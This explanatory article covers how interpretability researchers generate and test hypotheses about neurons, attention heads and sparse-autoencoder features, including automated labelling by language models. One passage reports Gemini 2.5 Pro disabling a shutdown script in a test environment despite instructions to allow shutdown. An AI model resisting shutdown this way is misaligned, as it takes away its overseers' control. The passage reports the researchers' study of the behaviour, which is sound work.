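# Generating Candidate Hypotheses Before Testing Them in Neural Network Interpretability

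## What a hypothesis about a network component says

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network computes its output by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. People write the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, and the finished network comes with no description of what its parts do. A researcher therefore has to start with a guess about what a part does, such as "this part detects an opening quotation mark", and then look for an experiment that could prove the guess wrong.

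### Neurons, attention heads and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. Because these results are added together, a researcher can isolate one and examine what it contributed.

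A component is any part of the network that a researcher studies as a unit, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. The smallest common example is a neuron in an MLP layer, whose activation is a single number. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the connections to zero, which made the remaining ones easier to follow. One of these models has a neuron whose activation is positive wherever a string opens, whether with a single or a double quotation mark. A neighbouring neuron has a positive activation on the double mark and a negative one on the single mark.

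An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones (researchers say it "attends" to them) and brings in information from those with high weight. In the same Python model, a head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quotation mark and carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model has to produce a matching mark. The two neurons and the head form a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out one behaviour.

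Many neurons in ordinary networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A popular explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so several concepts share a neuron, though Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons. Researchers have therefore looked for features that they can treat as units of meaning. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, made up of a particular mixture of many neurons.

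The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes a much longer list *a* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where σ leaves most entries at zero. It then reconstructs *x* as *Va* + *c*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *V* and the offsets *b* and *c* so that the reconstruction is close to *x* while few entries of *a* are nonzero. Each column of *V* is a feature, and the matching entry of *a* gives its strength on that input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes one such feature in a Gemma 2 model from Google. Its direction lines up with the tokens "hair", "Hair" and "hairs", and amplifying it made the model continue the words "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so calling this one the "hair" feature is already a hypothesis.

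### Decomposing, describing and validating

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. Researchers first decompose the network into components, either by using its existing neurons and heads or by training something like a sparse autoencoder. They then describe the functional role of each component. Finally, they validate the description, and if it fails, they return to an earlier step.

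On this account, the second step yields only candidate descriptions, which can sound right and still be false. Each describes a pattern seen from one angle, and usually several descriptions would fit the same pattern. A pattern in the inputs that activate a component is only a correlation. Reading the component's contribution directly as a list of promoted words leaves out its effects through later layers. People also tend to use concepts they already have, and the network may be using one they have no word for.

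A hypothesis about a component earns more trust when it predicts something its author did not use to form it. For example, Gao and colleagues worked out that one of their models judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a "bracket detector" over all the tokens so far. If that was correct, the average should shrink as the list got longer, and the model should begin to mistake nested lists for flat ones. The model did make this mistake on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

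Many of the tests use one of two interventions. Ablation removes a component's output while the rest of the network keeps running. Setting the output to zero is a crude way to do this because later layers may depend on its usual level. Many researchers instead substitute its average over a large set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies between inputs. Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output on a different input. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the researcher swaps in the component's output from "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. This test can't show whether the component carries information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

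Either intervention can show that a component matters, but neither is enough by itself to establish what the component does. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, tried to document a closely related habit. They checked ten interpretability papers, several of them among the best known in the field, for a section stating the assumptions under which the evidence would support a causal claim, and found none. Five of the papers treated a good score on some validation measure as causal support, and three more did so with caveats. The two that distinguished a good score from causal support were about how such measures fail.

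Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand and a single coder judged them, so the count shows that the habit exists in prominent work but is little evidence of how common it is. In their follow-up on thirty papers, two coders again found no such section, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to mention one.

### What activates a component and what it does

A functional hypothesis can have an input side, which describes what makes the component activate, and an output side, which describes what its activation does to later computation. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example that needs both. One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it pushes the model towards the concept of war. Together, these findings show that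 the feature promotes "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars.

Input-side and output-side descriptions also need different tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked input-side descriptions by having a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, then comparing the average activations. They checked output-side descriptions by amplifying the feature while the model under study wrote text, doing the same with two random features, and asking another language model which batch of text the description matched. Descriptions based on activating inputs did better on the first test, and those based on the words a feature promotes did better on the second, with gaps as high as 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence generally did best.

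Arad and colleagues found a similar split when they scored features at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in early layers tended to match the tokens that activated them, features in late layers tended to match the tokens they promoted, and few features did both. Many features in the middle layers scored low on both. One limitation is that the scores depend on translating a feature directly into vocabulary, so a feature that works through other features can score low on both.

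A label can also be right about one side of a component and wrong about the other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a clear recent example. It examines two features that were active when a model was given the question "What is the color of grass?" The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and breaks down the outputs of MLP layers. Both features activate on the word "green" and in green-related contexts, and both directly promote green-related tokens. Anyone working from this evidence would label both features "green" and expect both to contribute to the answer.

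Suppressing the second feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the first changed nothing. When the researchers traced which later features the first one feeds into, they found that these dealt with hexadecimal colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. They then asked the model for the hex value of green, and suppressing the first feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. So "green" was a fair description of what activates the first feature, but a wrong description of what it does when the model answers the question about grass. The researchers needed a differently worded question to find out what the right description might be.

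### The name mover heads of GPT-2 small

Some of the most fully stated roles are those of attention heads. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. One prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue it with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They call it indirect object identification because the missing word names the recipient. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Researchers still use the task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

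A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carries out this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the *name mover* heads produce the answer.

The researchers found the name movers by working backwards from the output. Using path patching, a restricted form of activation patching, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the final prediction, one head at a time, with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three of the heads, the replacement sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". These heads attended mostly to "Mary", so the researchers formed a two-part hypothesis that the heads attend to the correct name and copy whatever they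 attend to.

The second part goes well beyond the observation that prompted it, and it can be tested. Across 500 examples, the more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score (correlation above 0.81). The researchers also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later introduced a method that infers what heads do from their weights, and it also classed the three as copying names.

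Two other heads, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. "Attends to the correct name at the end of the sentence" is true of both groups, so an input-side description alone would not distinguish the heads that raise the correct name's score from those that lower it.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two "negative name mover" heads on ordinary web text and found that it had a broader role. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the prediction. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour a second "love", and lowering its score can make "war" more likely. When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions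 remained. The earlier label was accurate for sentences about Mary and John, but the head's role is not limited to names. A hypothesis about a component therefore needs to state the range of inputs it covers, as well as its two sides.

Even within this much-studied circuit, some roles rest on less evidence than others. Wang and colleagues list checks that they did not have time to run on the heads that detect repetition. They were also surprised that ablating all three name movers at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over their role. Someone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

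### How candidates should be found

Researchers formed the name mover hypothesis by looking at attention patterns on one kind of sentence. If they had started from something else, they might have proposed "copy suppression" first, or a label worse than either. Researchers disagree about how to find candidate hypotheses and how much it matters to find them well.

The oldest way to form a hypothesis about a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Another approach uses a language model to do this, since nobody can inspect millions of features by hand. Some researchers want to write down several rival explanations before running any experiment, so that they can design the experiment to distinguish between them.

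One view is that proposing hypotheses is easy and testing them is hard, which echoes an old distinction in the philosophy of science between discovery and justification. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. The stronger AI agents in the study usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more often went wrong later, through incomplete test plans or faulty code. The opposing view is that an experiment can only distinguish between explanations somebody has thought of, so a careful test of a poor list may only identify the best of the wrong answers.

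## Finding hypotheses by inspecting the inputs that activate a component

Many interpretability researchers think the first step is to look at the inputs that activate a component, without a list of expected answers, and form a hypothesis from the patterns they see.

### The case for looking first

A large network can draw on so many concepts that researchers who guess a component's function will usually be wrong, and the right answer may be something nobody would have listed. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The transformer learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, whereas a person would add the two numbers and start again from zero when the total passed the limit. Researchers understood the transformer's strategy only in retrospect.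 Similarly, some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, but someone listing candidates for a fish-detecting component would think of fins and scales first.

The same argument has come up in a dispute about sparse autoencoders. Two large evaluations hurt their reputation by finding that simpler methods were at least as good at detecting a given concept in text. Kantamneni and colleagues, for instance, used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier that used autoencoder features did no better than one that used the model's original activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the researcher supplies the concept in such tasks. They argue that autoencoders have an advantage when the researcher doesn't yet know the concept, as when finding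 out what makes a headline attract clicks, since nobody can train a classifier for a concept they haven't thought of.

This division is best read as a rule of thumb, because Peng and colleagues made it by sorting existing results and acknowledge some recent successes with known concepts. A concept they call "unknown" may still be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is might not know that it predicts clicks. Inspection is good at finding concepts of this kind, but less good at finding ones that people have no word for.

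Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) call sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for finding unexpected things. One was that a model internally represents whether it knows facts about a given person or thing. But once there is a clear target, they recommend building a dataset to investigate it.

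### Reading the examples

The researcher first runs a dataset through the model and records the component's activation on every input. In a language model, the component has an activation at each token, and researchers can score a passage by its highest activation. Image models are often convolutional networks, which apply each small filter at every position in the image. A filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel or feature map. Researchers usually treat the whole channel as one component and score an image by the channel's average activation.

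The researcher then ranks the inputs by score and examines the top ten or twenty. It helps to mark where the activation occurs, by highlighting the tokens with high values in text, or by enlarging the activation grid to the size of the image and outlining the regions where it is strongest. Finally, the researcher writes a sentence stating what the marked parts have in common.

Examples from Peng and colleagues show how comparing several inputs narrows the possibilities. One autoencoder feature activates on a passage about Byzantine art, which would fit "art history" or "the word 'Byzantine'". It also activates on a passage about clashes between the Blues and Greens in Constantinople, which doesn't discuss art or use that word. Other passages mention the Eastern Roman Empire in French and Spanish, so the pattern can't be a particular English phrase. The label "the Byzantine Empire" fits all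 of them. A language model wrote that label, but a person would reason in the same way.

Another of their features shows how the dataset limits what a reader can conclude. It comes from an autoencoder trained on congressional speeches, and its label describes criticism of inaction or lack of progress by Congress. The examples do contain complaints about inaction, but because every text in the dataset is a speech to Congress, a reader can't tell whether the feature responds only to complaints about Congress or to complaints about inaction in general. To find out, a researcher would have to test it on complaints about inaction by others, such as a landlord or a football manager.

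Attention lets earlier text affect a component's activation at a marked token, so a component may activate on a full stop because of something two sentences back. A quick way to check is to change the earlier words and see whether the activation falls.

Inputs that don't activate the component are also worth inspecting. If the top examples are all photographs of brown dogs, they fit "dogs", "brown" and "fur" equally well. A brown sofa or a white poodle that doesn't activate the component would rule out at least one of these. It also makes sense to set some inputs aside at the start for testing the hypothesis later.

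### Sampling the rest of the range and grouping the examples

The top-ranked examples show only a very small part of a component's activity. If a component activates on 10,000 passages, a researcher who reads the top 20 has seen one in 500 of them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the criticism that extreme examples can miss a feature that produces only 70% of the maximum activation. The top examples can also depend on the dataset. For one neuron in Google's language model BERT, different datasets produced top examples that suggested different patterns.

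One remedy is to divide the range of activations from zero to the maximum into bands, perhaps ten of equal width, and read a few randomly chosen inputs from each. A plain random sample would work less well because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones.

Suppose the top examples for a component are all about the Byzantine Empire. If the middle activation bands contain medieval Greece and the lower ones other empires, the activation may track how closely a text is related to Byzantium, and the hypothesis should describe that gradation. If the middle bands are full of recipes, the component is probably polysemantic and needs a second description. If many texts about Byzantium produce no activation, the label is too broad. The lowest bands are the hardest to interpret because weak activations may have no effect on later layers, and a researcher who tries to describe all of them may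 end up describing noise.

Grouping the examples before reading them helps when a component responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. Someone reading a single ranked list might search for a property that cats and cars share, or might dismiss the cars as errors if there were few of them. To cluster the inputs, a researcher represents each one as a list of numbers, such as the activations of the whole layer, and uses an algorithm to group similar lists. The researcher then describes each group separately, including small groups that would be easy to miss in a ranked list. Wei and colleagues clustered activations from the training set to study how a classifier represents a whole class of objects. They generated an image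 for each cluster, and these images revealed different facets of the class.

Clustering can also separate examples that belong together. Another neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to many kinds of ball. A clustering algorithm might well sort the neuron's examples into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, and the researcher would have to notice that they are all balls.

### Synthesizing an input

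Feature visualization replaces the search through a dataset with a calculation. The researcher starts from an image of random noise, *x*, and computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the component's activation *a*(*x*). Every pixel then moves a little in the direction that raises the activation:

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

Here *η* is the step size. Olah and colleagues repeated the step 2,560 times for most of their images. The method suits images because a pixel's brightness can change by small amounts, whereas tokens are discrete.

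The argument for synthesizing images is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so they may not show whether a component responds to the eye or to the face. A synthesized image only needs to contain what raises the activation.

Optimizing an image without constraints to activate a component produces fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly, so researchers have to make the result more natural. They may penalize fine detail, although this also suppresses genuine edges. They may also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. Or they can restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the image come from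 the component and which from the generative network. Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from unconstrained synthesis to natural examples. More natural images are easier to interpret, but they carry a greater risk of misleading correlations and so are weaker evidence of what causes the component to activate.

A single synthesized image can also suggest too narrow a hypothesis. For one neuron, the calculation gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, adding a term to the calculation that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the researchers changed their hypothesis to the texture of dog fur. Natural examples broadly confirmed this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. However, the added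 term can introduce unrelated objects, and Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example.

### Natural images against synthesized ones

Borowski and colleagues tested which kind of image better helps people understand a component. They used channels from Inception V1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied. In each trial, a participant saw up to nine images that strongly activated a channel, usually alongside images that activated it least. The participant then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate the channel.

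In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after seeing synthesized ones. They did little better than chance with no example images. Natural images also made them more confident and almost four seconds faster on average. Natural images had the same advantage in a second experiment with 23 participants, where people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Natural images also helped more than synthesized ones on channels chosen because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

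The second experiment also varied which images participants saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% if the image was natural and about 65% if it was synthesized. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for natural images and 72% for synthesized ones. This supports the advice to look at many examples, including some that do not activate the component, at least when the examples are natural.

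Natural examples had an advantage because the photographs participants judged were also natural. Borowski and colleagues respond that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. A more serious limitation is that the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range. A participant who believed that a fur-detecting channel detected dogs would have answered most trials correctly, so the experiment barely tests the claim that synthesized images separate the features that activate a channel from those that merely occur alongside them.

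Much of the same team therefore designed a second test around that claim, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a different part hidden by a square of an averaged colour, such as grey-brown. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that the channel responded to a dog's eye would choose the copy with the eye visible.

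The team recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took part. The online participants were right 67% of the time with synthesized images, and between 66% and 67% with natural images, with a mixture of the two, or with natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Without any examples, they were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was least hidden would have been right about 63% of the time.

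Synthesized images thus showed no special advantage in the setting that should have suited them best. Natural images also lost most of their value, which suggests that people in the first experiment had often learned what sort of picture activates a channel but not which part of the picture matters. The fixed-size square could not always cover the responsible region neatly, and results varied considerably between channels. Even so, a researcher who forms a hypothesis from either kind of image has reason to try covering or changing the supposed cause before relying on it.

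### Scoring a component against a fixed list

Reading examples takes time, and two readers may describe the same examples differently. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step by fixing the set of possible descriptions in advance. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images that people had labelled with more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where in an image a concept such as "dog" appears.

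For each channel, the method finds the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It enlarges the channel's grid to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, which gives a mask *M*. It then compares the mask with the region *L* that people labelled with a given concept, using a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

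The numerator counts the pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts those in at least one, both summed over many images. A channel whose mask matched the labelled region exactly would score 1. Bau and colleagues treat a channel as a detector for a concept if it scores above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 10,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 30,000, and they overlap on 4,000. The union is 36,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000 / 36,000, or about 0.11. This is above the cut-off of 0.04, so the channel counts as a dog detector even though 60% of its mask lies outside any dog. If another channel's 10,000-pixel mask lies entirely within regions labelled "sky", which cover 300,000 pixels, its score is 10,000 / 300,000, or about 0.03, and it doesn't count as a sky detector. A channel can never count as a detector for a concept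 that covers more than 25 times the area of its mask. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable, so the method is more dependable for comparing networks than for naming a particular channel.

A fixed list makes it easy to examine every channel in a network and to answer questions that would take a person too much work by reading examples. Bau and colleagues, for instance, replaced each channel in a 256-channel layer with a random mixture of all the channels, without losing information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which is evidence that individual channels are more meaningful than arbitrary combinations.

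The method can only propose concepts on its list. If a channel responds to a concept that Broden lacks, it will get a low score or the label of a similar concept. In one case the method chose "crosswalk" for a channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines". The person's description may be the better hypothesis, but testing this would require images of other things with horizontal lines, such as blinds or staircases. Choosing only the highest-scoring concept also hides the second concept that a polysemantic channel responds to.

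Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether labels described most of a channel's top-activating image regions. They used channels for which earlier human descriptions had proved convincing. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, where many channels respond to objects, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The researchers attribute the method's low first-layer score to the Broden dataset, which has too few colours and textures to describe what early channels respond to.

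### When to turn from looking to testing

Someone who looks without a list also needs a way to decide when to stop. Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, offers one in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). He divides a project into four phases. In ideation, researchers choose a problem; in exploration, they aim only to gain information; in understanding, they test hypotheses; and in distillation, they turn the findings into a few well-supported claims that others can check.

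Nanda thinks that newcomers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding phase when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel they have failed when they don't. He advises them to run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways, and keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. He thinks finding the right question is most of the work, and that a precise hypothesis often comes easily afterward.

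In his view, a researcher should start testing once they can write down specific hypotheses and have some idea of what evidence would show them to be true or false. "What changes in a language model when developers train it to chat?" is a question for exploration. One testable hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special token that marks the end of the user's turn. The researcher may return to exploring after getting a strange result or finding that a hypothesis was badly framed.

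Nanda and colleagues describe a case that shows the move from generating a hypothesis to testing it, although it concerns a whole model and not a component. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, clarifying which instruction took priority should make it comply. They added a sentence stating that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time.

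Nanda and colleagues also recommend a time limit, because exploration can take months and produce nothing. They aim to know within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. By the end of the agreed time, researchers should try to show that their findings make something possible, such as a correct prediction or better performance on a practical task. If they can't, they should extend the time at most once. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer restrictions, pursuing an interesting question or odd behaviour until they understand it and using practical tasks mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues regard that team as unusually successful at exploratory work but doubt that most researchers could do without the limits. Both groups draw on experience, and neither compares projects run in the two ways.

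## Having language models write the hypotheses

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a whole network. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the researchers spent six hours describing 100 neurons, about 3.6 minutes each. The model studied, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers. At that pace, one person would need almost 14 years of full-time work to describe them all.

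Many researchers therefore have a language model read the evidence a person would have read and write a label, a short description of what the component does. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce labelled all of those neurons for about $21,000, or less than five cents each. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. On this view, hypotheses can be generated cheaply in bulk, and they should improve as language models do.

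In the systems below, the labelling model works only from evidence that researchers hand to it, unlike the agents that run their own experiments.

### The explainer and the simulator

Most of these systems follow a design from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method step by step in *Automated Interpretability*.

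The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They gave GPT-4 top excerpts for a neuron as lists of tokens, each token paired with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked it for a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from strongly activating excerpts than from random ones.

GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. This time it received the description and some text without activations, and it had to predict the neuron's activation at every token. It couldn't see the examples behind the description, so it could predict well only if the description was informative. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *t* and the predicted ones *p*:

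*r* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*pᵢ* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)² · Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²]

Here *t̄* and *p̄* are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and a score near 0 means that they are no help. Suppose the test text is "My cat chased a dog" and there are two candidate labels, "cats" and "pets":

| Token | True activation | Predicted from "cats" | Predicted from "pets" |
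|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The label "cats" scores 0.75 and "pets" scores 0.98. The "pets" predictions are too high on both animals, but correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 for both would give the same score.

A real test uses many excerpts, and the score depends on which ones. Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

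They had a stricter test as well, which they called ablation scoring. While GPT-2 XL runs, the researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They compare this with the movement when they replace the activations with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − (change using predictions) / (change using the average)

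A score of 1 means that the model behaves as it would with the neuron unaltered, and a score of 0 means that the label was no more useful than the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

### From 2023 to now

The first results were poor. OpenAI's post "Language models can explain neurons in language models" reported labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Most of those well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Choi and colleagues report that the average score was 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

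Low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, since no short description will predict a polysemantic neuron well. Bills and colleagues tested this by adjusting the component to fit its label. They started from a random direction in a layer's activations, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to match the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the explainer could write a high-scoring label when the component allowed one, although the procedure favors directions that are easy to describe, whether or not GPT-2 XL uses them. Paulo and colleagues later found that sparse autoencoder features scored significantly higher than neurons.

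Labels for neurons have improved too. On Choi and colleagues' 100 test neurons, the explainer's labels averaged 0.61 and the human expert's averaged 0.55. The rise from 0.151 is partly due to changes in the measurement. Choi and colleagues studied a different network on different text, and their simulator was a small model they had trained for the job on machine-written labels. With an ordinary Llama model as the simulator, the explainer's labels averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. The explainer also wrote 25 labels for each neuron, while the expert wrote about three. The results therefore support the claim that a model can match a careful person at this task, but they are weaker evidence that it does better with the same number of attempts.

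Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond text in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They applied it to LLaVA 1.5, a model with 352,256 neurons that answers questions about pictures. GPT-4o could describe the image regions that activated a neuron, but it couldn't reliably locate objects in a new image, so they used an image segmentation model as the simulator instead. Given the label "concept related to lamps", the segmentation model outlines the lamps in a photograph, and the simulated activation is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere.

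OpenAI argued for automation on the grounds that better models would write better explanations. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 is mixed. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores rose only slowly with the size of the explainer, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those from Llama 3.1 70B or a person. Paulo and colleagues hadn't adapted their instructions to Claude, and today's models are far more capable. Still, if explainers of different ability reach similar scores on the same examples, the examples may be limiting them.

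### Cheaper scores

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this precision is mostly unnecessary for autoencoder features. Each feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good label should above all separate the passages that activate it from those that don't.

In the simplest test, called detection, a model receives a label, such as "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", and five passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, particular tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right place. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

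Scoring 100,000 features by detection with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. The cheaper scores aren't necessarily less trustworthy. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

Because scoring takes little compute, it is also practical to test labels on text that does not activate the component. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, shows why this is needed with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activating passage, so its recall is high, but it also covers many passages that do not activate the feature, so its precision is low. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". *Beyond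 Top Activations* (2025) objects that most evaluations use only the top-activating inputs, which measures only recall, so the broad label would pass.

Adding random passages does little to expose the broad label, because few of them contain the word "stop", so the label would correctly predict no activation on nearly all of them. The test needs passages with "stop" in other settings, such as "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

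### Writing several labels and keeping the best

When scoring takes little compute, the explainer can write many labels for the same component, and the researcher can keep the one with the highest score. Choi and colleagues found that this was their most effective improvement. They varied the number of excerpts and the worked example in the instructions so that the labels would differ.

For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts produced:

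- "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" (score 0.01)
- technical or context-specific terms (0.04)
- mentions of stability, reliability or quality (0.08)
- tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" (0.28)
- word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" (0.86)

All five labels are reasonable guesses from the same kind of evidence. "Stability" even looks like the sort of concept a researcher hopes to find, and the explainer probably derived it from fragments such as "stab". Without it, the procedure would have chosen capital letters.

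Choi and colleagues measured how the best score, averaged over 2,000 neurons, grows with the number of labels. The score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law that levels off towards a ceiling. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 labels predicted the results for 26 to 50.

Choi and colleagues could raise the limit on label scores by changing the explainer. After they trained GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, sampling 50 labels from the trained model worked as well as sampling about 150 from the original. Asking the model to reason step by step or showing it more worked examples made the labels more alike and seemed to lower scores. Choi and colleagues suspect that lost variety is the reason, but extra examples also lowered scores when the explainer wrote only one label, which lost variety can't explain.

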